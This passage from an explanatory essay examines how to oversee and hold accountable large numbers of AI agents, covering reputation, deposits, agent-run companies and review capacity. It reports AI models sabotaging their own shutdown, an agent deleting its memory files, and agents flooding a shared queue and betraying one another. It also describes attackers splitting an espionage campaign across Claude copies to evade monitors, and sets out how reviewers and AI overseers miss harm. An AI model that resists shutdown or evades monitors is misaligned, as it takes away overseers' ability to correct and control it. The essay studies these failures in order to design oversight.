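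In Friedman and Resnick's model, each player uses one name at a time, so a player on probation earns only what a newcomer earns. But an agent's owner can register many names on the same day and leave them idle while the agent trades under an established one. If probation only requires waiting, all the idle names complete it together.

An agent then needs only three names to get around a two-round probation. It cheats under the first name, drops it and registers a replacement. It cheats under the second and third names in the next two rounds, and by then the replacement has finished probation. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, earning 5 a round instead of 3, without ever having to trade as a newcomer again.

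Waiting deters cheats only if each waiting name adds its own cost. The market could require every newcomer to do unpaid computation worth 1.5 a round. A spare name would then cost 3 over two rounds, more than the 2 it could gain by cheating. But honest newcomers would have to do the work too. If newcomers could earn 1 a round while they waited, as in the example, a company with spare computing power might even make money from its spare names.

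### Why 91 copies are not 91 witnesses

Even when an owner starts many agents for honest reasons, the agents' opinions may add little to one another. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 agents chose the same branch name. In a fiction workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although they had no guidance on subject matter. Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and their context.

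A standard formula from statistics shows what this does to evidence. Suppose *n* agents each estimate how reliable a seller is, and *r* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent witnesses. If the tenth company's 91 agents have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two independent witnesses, and adding a million more would not raise the figure above two. Anthropic did not measure this correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration. A correlation of 0.1 would make the 91 agents worth about nine witnesses.

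Similarity also weakens punishment by peers. Shunning works when most members behave well and one does not. If every copy cheats in the same round, no honest member is left to shun the others. Anthropic's agents did this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though they could talk to one another.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different companies' models. But it still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation. A marketplace could allow for this by counting reviews from agents with the same model and owner as little more than one review.

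This similarity also has an advantage. If one copy cheats in certain circumstances, another copy with the same instructions and tools probably would too. An institution can therefore learn a lot about the other copies from one copy's conduct, which helps it decide what a record should describe.

### What to attach a record to

The simplest remedy is to attach every agent's record to its principal. The Seoul firm couldn't escape a complaint by deleting its agent, and a hundred copies would share one reputation. In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the information this requires "thin identity". It connects each action by an AI system to a human who may have to answer for it. They compare it to the rules that make banks verify their customers.

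Holding principals responsible for their agents works well against copying and deletion, provided that someone checks the principals. It also gives a company a reason to supervise its agents, since one bad agent harms the reputation of all of them. But some principals will hide behind shell companies, live abroad or have no money to pay a fine.

Some people have good reasons to remain anonymous, such as a patient whose agent looks for advice about a disease. Friedman and Resnick designed a certificate for them. An intermediary checks each person's true identity and issues only one certificate per person for each marketplace or forum. The person sends a new pseudonym in encrypted form, and the intermediary signs it without reading it, like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Others can then see that the owner has only one pseudonym there, but even the intermediary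 doesn't know whose it is. This prevents people from escaping a bad reputation under a new pseudonym or voting more than once. However, a victim can't sue for compensation without knowing who the owner is.

Deposits need less information about the principal. Suppose every name in the probation example requires a deposit of 2.5, which the owner can withdraw one round after its last deal. A cheater gains 2 but forfeits a deposit worth 2.25 to it today, so it loses overall if the market always catches cheating. If the market catches only half of all cheaters, the deposit has to be about 4.5. Spare names are no longer useful, because each one needs its own deposit. An honest newcomer that gets its 2.5 back after ten rounds loses about 1.6 from having the money tied up, compared with 3.8 under probation.

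A deposit requires someone with the authority to decide who has cheated. Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee instead, which everyone pays for each new name, so nobody has to judge conduct. But a fee high enough to deter wealthy players can exclude poor ones. In their example, a wealthy player cares about money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee has to be about 100 to stop wealthy players from cheating and returning under a new name, but a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from taking part. Deposits have a similar weakness, because a sum that is trivial for a large company could keep a one-person business out.

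An owner's reputation and deposit don't show that a new version of its agent works well. Showing that requires records of past jobs that identify the model version, instructions and tools used. Useful records take time to build. An agent that fails in 1% of jobs has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure. Over about 300 jobs, that chance falls to 5%. If the owner updates the agent every 100 jobs, no version will complete enough jobs to build a convincing record.

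Copying can help a new version of an agent build a track record quickly. If 91 copies of one version each complete ten jobs a week and pool their results, that version has a record of 910 jobs after a week. Pooling is reasonable only if the copies are alike, and outsiders need proof of what each copy is running. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), researchers have not yet fully solved how to link user, code and responsibility in a way that others can verify.

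Version records also let owners shed a bad reputation by changing a few lines of the instructions and announcing a new version. A registry could carry complaints, but not praise, over to each new version. An owner who really fixed a fault would then get no credit until the new version had proved itself.

The marketplace could also limit how many agents each principal may run. With a limit of five, the tenth company would have five of 14 votes instead of 91 of 100. But the other nine would then have a reason to start four more agents each, whether or not they needed them. All ten would end up with equal shares, as under one vote per principal, but the marketplace would have 50 agents to serve. Limits make more sense for protecting shared capacity, such as the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded. Limits also depend on knowing who owns which agent, and a marketplace can count the accounts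 on its own system but not the copies on a company's private machines.

### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues think it isn't enough to hold the owners of AI agents responsible. If an employee commits a crime that the employer neither ordered nor could have foreseen, the law punishes the employee, who was in the best position to prevent it. Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents to create many similar cases, because owners use them to avoid supervising every decision.

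They imagine a man who lets an agent improve his home internet connection. It starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a crowdsourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI visits because one of the participants had connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Even if the law allowed courts to penalise the responsible agent, a court would first have to decide how many agents there were.

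Arbel and colleagues argue that agents should be counted by their goals, and illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty did won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will deter them. "Thick identity" means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law would treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

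Nobody can yet read an agent's goals reliably, so Arbel and colleagues propose an indirect solution called the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People would own the company, but AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its managing agent would hold a secret digital key and could let other agents do limited things, such as spend up to $100. The law would treat any action under the company's key as the company's own, whichever copy of an agent took it.

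The managing agent then has to decide whom to count as part of itself. If it gives broad permissions to a copy with different goals, that copy may waste the company's money or commit a crime for which the company pays. A manager that needs the money for its own goals will share power only with agents it trusts. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money and computing power, leaving those that act as coherent units, without anyone outside having to find out what the agents want.

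An A-corp handles several of the earlier problems well. If the Seoul firm ran its translation business as an A-corp, two forks of its agent would draw on the same funds, so it wouldn't matter which fork had to keep the promise to Inês. If both were deleted, the money would still be available to compensate her. Replacing the model wouldn't cancel the debt, though the record of translation quality would still become outdated.

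The weak point of A-corps is that agents might create many companies instead of many copies of themselves. Arbel and colleagues reply that each new A-corp would have to register and raise capital, and that a company like AT&T doesn't create millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would need people to manage them, whereas agents might run a thousand small companies cheaply. The capital requirement would therefore have to be the main limit on new companies, which makes it another form of deposit.

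The amount an A-corp holds also limits what the law can deter. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had put in. If an A-corp holds $10,000 and has a 50% chance of getting caught, it can expect to lose at most $5,000, so a fraud worth more than that is still profitable. Courts could make owners pay the rest if they had given the company too little capital or used it to hide fraud, but the owners would again be difficult to find and sue.

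Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because some traders prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They want the law to require registration for agents that take significant actions, and to make businesses check the credentials of agents they deal with. A registry would hold each company's public key and could record what each agent may do, so a check would take a fraction of a second. The credential wouldn't have to reveal the company's owner to the other party, but investigators could find out who it is.

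### Punishing an agent that forgets

Many agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones, but the threat of a fine can still deter them. An agent needs to know about the penalty when it acts, and the penalty has to threaten something that matters to its goals. Similarly, people obey laws they have never been punished for breaking, because they know the penalty in advance.

The marketplace can supply that knowledge by putting the rules and the agent's current standing into the agent's instructions. In the simulated market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms received such a notice every round. The institution then keeps the record, so the agent doesn't have to. This works only if the agent reads the notice, and the notice should come from a source the agent can't edit. Ash, the agent that deleted its own memory files in *Agents of Chaos*, could have deleted a record of its fines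 just as easily.

Finding something that the agent stands to lose is harder. An A-corp's manager with a long-term goal needs money and computing power to pursue it, so a fine is a threat even if the manager doesn't remember the last one. An agent that exists only to book one flight has no use for next month's budget. If breaking a rule gets the flight booked, a fine that arrives afterward doesn't interfere with the agent's goal. The marketplace can block the booking or refuse the agent's credentials while the task is running, but later penalties have to work through the owner.

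Deletion is an equally uncertain threat. An agent that cares only about its task loses nothing by being deleted if a copy can finish the work. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they read in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own. But the evidence is thin, because it depends on how models respond to a sentence in a prompt.

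Developers can also punish a model through training, which changes its behaviour without leaving any memory of the offence. But this affects every agent that runs on the model, including those of customers who had no part in the offence, so it is more like a product recall than a punishment.

When an agent is short-lived, deterrence depends mostly on its owner, who remembers a fine and can change the agent's instructions, restrict its permissions or stop using it. But the owner can act only after finding out what the agent did, and by then other copies may have done the same thing many times.

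## Can people oversee agents that act faster than they do?

How soon an owner finds out what its agents did depends on how much of their activity people can check. If a company has 100 agents that each act once every two seconds, they take 180,000 actions an hour in total. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, or about 0.07% of them. Checking every action would require 1,500 reviewers, or 15 per agent.

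Thirty seconds is an optimistic estimate when agents work together, because the reason for one agent's action may lie in a plan that a second agent made after reading a message from a third. Reid and colleagues point out that no single log then holds the whole chain of reasoning. They suggest that agents attach a readable note to every handoff, stating the task, its objective and which agents sent and received it.

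### What a sample can find

Checking actions at random works well for common faults. If 1% of actions are faulty, an hour's sample of 120 has a 70% chance of including at least one. But if only one of the 1.44 million actions the agents take in an eight-hour day is disastrous, the reviewer has a 1 in 1,500 chance of seeing it. A reviewer who checks 960 actions in a day and finds no faults can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.3%, but that still allows for up to about 4,500 faulty actions.

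The company could instead have software score every action for risk and send the reviewer only the most dangerous ones. This makes much better use of her 120 checks, since deleting a database matters more than reading a file. But it works only if the software raises very few false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it sends the reviewer about 1,800 an hour, fifteen times what she can read. The software may also miss harm that builds up from steps that each look innocent, as in the espionage campaign that hackers split among separate copies of Claude.

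Reviewers also get worse as their workload grows. Reid and colleagues warn that people who approve requests all day start to trust the system and approve by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge its work. They recommend a maximum load per reviewer, above which the company has to slow its agents, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. The company can test reviewers by planting known errors. If a reviewer catches 45 out of 50 with plenty of time but only 30 at her normal pace, her workload is making her miss 15 more.

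### A flood that no agent intended

A person who read every action would still miss some failures. The agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment flooded the system by running background programs that contacted it 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one job for every 20,500 requests.

Each agent has a reason to ask more often. If ten agents each send one request a second to a system that fills every free slot with a request picked at random, each agent gets a tenth of the slots. If one agent starts sending 30 requests a second, it sends 30 of every 39 requests and gets 77% of the slots. Once the other nine copy it, each agent is back to a tenth, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. A person reviewing any one of those requests would see an ordinary job waiting its turn.

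People can spot the flood by counting requests instead of reading them, and a simple program can do the counting. Preventing the flood is harder. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, though it cautions that this depends on their prompts, their motivations and how readily the underlying model collaborates. The agents might agree to send only one request every ten seconds. But an agent that broke the agreement would still gain slots, and Anthropic's agents betrayed one another in the prisoner's dilemma even though they could talk. If the system ignored all but one request per agent every ten seconds, agents would gain nothing by sending more, as long as they couldn't open extra accounts.

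### The flash crash

Financial markets faced a similar problem before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion and list automated trading as one contributor.

Economic news from Europe had made prices unsteady all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the US futures regulator, recounts that one firm then used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth over $4 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., according to the regulators' staff report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Including those 35,000, investors who wanted to get out had sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those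 who wanted to get in had bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safety mechanism at the CME exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. The selling program kept running until 2:51, by which time prices were rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

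CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. The exchange has an interest in that conclusion, but the staff report also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those five seconds. A program detected the danger and stopped the trading without human review, and other programs presumably placed many of the new orders. The pause lasted a sixth of the time the reviewer in the example needs for one action. People understood the event much later; the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the staff's full findings to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

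The pause also covered only one contract. Chilton describes how traders who exploit price differences between markets moved to other venues, spreading the disruption widely within minutes.

### Whether halts calm a market

US exchanges adopted rules for halting the whole stock market in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and revised them in 2012. Under the revised rules, a computer compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close every second. A fall of 7% stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

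The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On 16 March, it began one second after the market opened. The exchanges and an industry regulator, advised by six financial firms, concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less after each reopening, but the reviewers ran these markets or traded on them, and nobody knows how the same days would have gone without a halt. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

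Other researchers are less favourable towards trading halts. If investors know what will trigger a halt, they may rush to sell before they no longer can, which can speed up a fall. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect". In the model, prices swing more widely and trading surges as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Market data supported the model's predictions. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and added to its volatility. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) calculates that a halt does less harm if it is triggered by how much prices are swinging rather than by how far they have fallen.

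The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* calls the research on trading halts mixed but gives two reasons to keep them. Halts give traders a chance to reconsider, and they let the systems that process trades and collect payments catch up.

Agents could produce a magnet effect too. If a marketplace announces that it will stop all purchases for an hour once orders reach 10,000 a minute, an agent that must buy today and sees the rate at 9,000 has a reason to order immediately. Agents that share a model may all do so at the same moment.

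### Who could halt an open network

An exchange can stop trading because every trade goes through its computers. Agents in open environments have no shared system like this, and nobody has the authority to create one for everybody. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator in these environments could halt a failure as it spread. Several platforms would have to stop together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered the halt.

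Even the US market halts rely on people who know one another and practise together. Before each of the four halts in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators as the index approached the threshold. CME does not receive the automatic signal, so its staff stopped the related futures by hand when they heard the announcement. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in total during the four delays. In a minute, the 100 agents in the example would take 3,000 actions.

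A halt for agents would also need a trigger. The stock market has an index that measures trouble in one number, but agents that send emails, change code and sign contracts have no equivalent. Stopping agents can also do damage, because a server they were halfway through rebuilding may not work at all, whereas an unsold share is much the same after 15 minutes. If copies of one model all restart together, they may cause the same jam again, so an operator would have to restart them a few at a time.

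Companies that agents depend on could each stop part of the network. A payment firm can freeze transfers, a cloud provider can switch off machines, and a developer can stop serving a model that runs on its own computers. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that slowing one of several connected markets leads traders to move to another. Agents might similarly switch to another company, and an agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer needs neither the cloud provider nor the developer.

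### Choosing what has to wait

Delays are easier to impose in a marketplace that agents want to use. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to an energy supplier after a small price cut. The sudden demand leads the supplier to raise its price, so the agents all move to another supplier, which then raises its price too. Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between a decision and the resulting transaction. If the agents of 10,000 households switch at once, the supplier gains 10,000 customers in a minute. If the marketplace makes each switch wait a random time of up to 30 days, about 330 customers arrive each day, and the supplier has time to adjust.

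Limiting how fast each agent may act also gives people time. If someone needs five minutes to notice a problem, the 100 agents take 15,000 actions in the meantime. A limit of one action per agent per minute reduces this to 500. But speed limits offer little protection against harm that takes a single action, such as deleting a database.

A company can require a person's approval for irreversible actions and let agents do everything else freely. One reviewer who handles 120 requests an hour can keep up if about one action in 1,500 needs approval. If one in 1,000 does, the reviewer receives 180 requests an hour. After eight hours, 480 actions are waiting, and the newest will wait four hours. The company then has to hire a second reviewer or run a third fewer agents, or the reviewer will probably start to rush.

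It can also be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. A company can cancel a coffee order, for example, only until the supplier ships it. Reid and colleagues suggest making more actions reversible by adding a clearance period before a deal becomes final. This works only if the other side waits too. If the supplier's agent buys the beans as soon as the order arrives, cancelling just moves the loss to the supplier.

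Agents can also decide when to involve a person, so nobody has to read thousands of routine actions. Many did this in the backend experiment, when they made a truce and asked for a person. Anthropic gives the example of an agent told to "buy me new shoes", which has to work out the size, budget and deadline. If an interruption costs the user $2 worth of time and returning the wrong pair costs $30, the agent should ask when it thinks the chance of a mistake is above 2/30, or about 7%.

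This depends on agents recognising that they might be wrong. In the July attack on Hugging Face, METR found only a handful of agents that considered telling a person, and none that told one. Copies of one model may also get stuck at the same point. If 100 agents ask the same question at once and the reviewer takes 30 seconds to answer each separately, the last one waits 50 minutes. Software that groups identical questions would let the reviewer answer once.

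### AI overseers

Another AI model could read all 180,000 actions an hour and refer only the doubtful ones to a person. How well this works depends on whether the overseer makes the same mistakes as the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that language models used as judges may share errors with the system they assess, or be too agreeable towards it. Similarly, the AI agents METR used to read transcripts from the July attack tended to adopt the attackers' viewpoint.

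Suppose the agents make one harmful mistake in every 1,000 actions, or 180 an hour. An overseer that independently misses 10% of them lets 18 through. A second independent overseer would cut that to about two. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding the overseer shares, so it misses all 90 of those. It also misses 9 of the other 90, for a total of 99. A second copy of the same overseer would lower the total only to about 91.

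A company could reduce this problem by choosing an overseer from a different developer, though models trained on similar text may still share some errors. It could also plant mistakes to measure how many the overseer misses, but this only tests for mistakes somebody has already thought of. Fixed programs are better when the check only requires counting, as with the flooded job queue. People would still need to check a random sample of the actions the overseer approved, because no one would otherwise see them.

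### What European law assumes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much. They must also be able to override its decisions and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

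The Act requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it operates, but it does not require a person to approve every action. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. People could do this for an occasional match, but not for 180,000 actions an hour.

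These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is written for a particular system that someone can watch and stop. That fits a company's hiring agent fairly well, although courts have yet to decide whether one reviewer for 100 fast agents counts as effective oversight. It fits much less well when agents from twenty companies cause a jam, because each company can stop only its own. Article 14 also covers only high-risk systems, which would usually exclude an agent that merely buys coffee.

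### The cost of waiting

Companies use agents largely for their speed, so a rule that makes agents wait for people could remove the reason to use them. This is a good objection to reviewing everything. An agent that takes two seconds per action finishes a job of 1,500 actions in 50 minutes. If a person spent 30 seconds checking every action, the job would take more than 13 hours.

But few actions need to be slow. If only one of the 1,500 actions needs approval, and the agent waits ten minutes for it, the job takes an hour instead of 50 minutes. Even if a person spends 30 seconds checking every tenth action, the job takes just over two hours. The company keeps most of the benefit if it chooses the right actions to delay.

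This reply is weaker when being first matters. If two agents want the last 100 bags of coffee and one waits ten minutes for approval, the other gets them. A company that loses enough deals this way will be tempted to drop the approval step. Reid and colleagues warn that fully automated arrangements may win out over those that involve people, because they are faster and more efficient.

A marketplace can remove that advantage by making everyone wait. It could collect orders for ten minutes and then allocate the coffee among all the buyers, so an agent would gain nothing by ordering first. On the open internet, a cautious company can delay only its own agents, and it has to decide which deals it is willing to lose.
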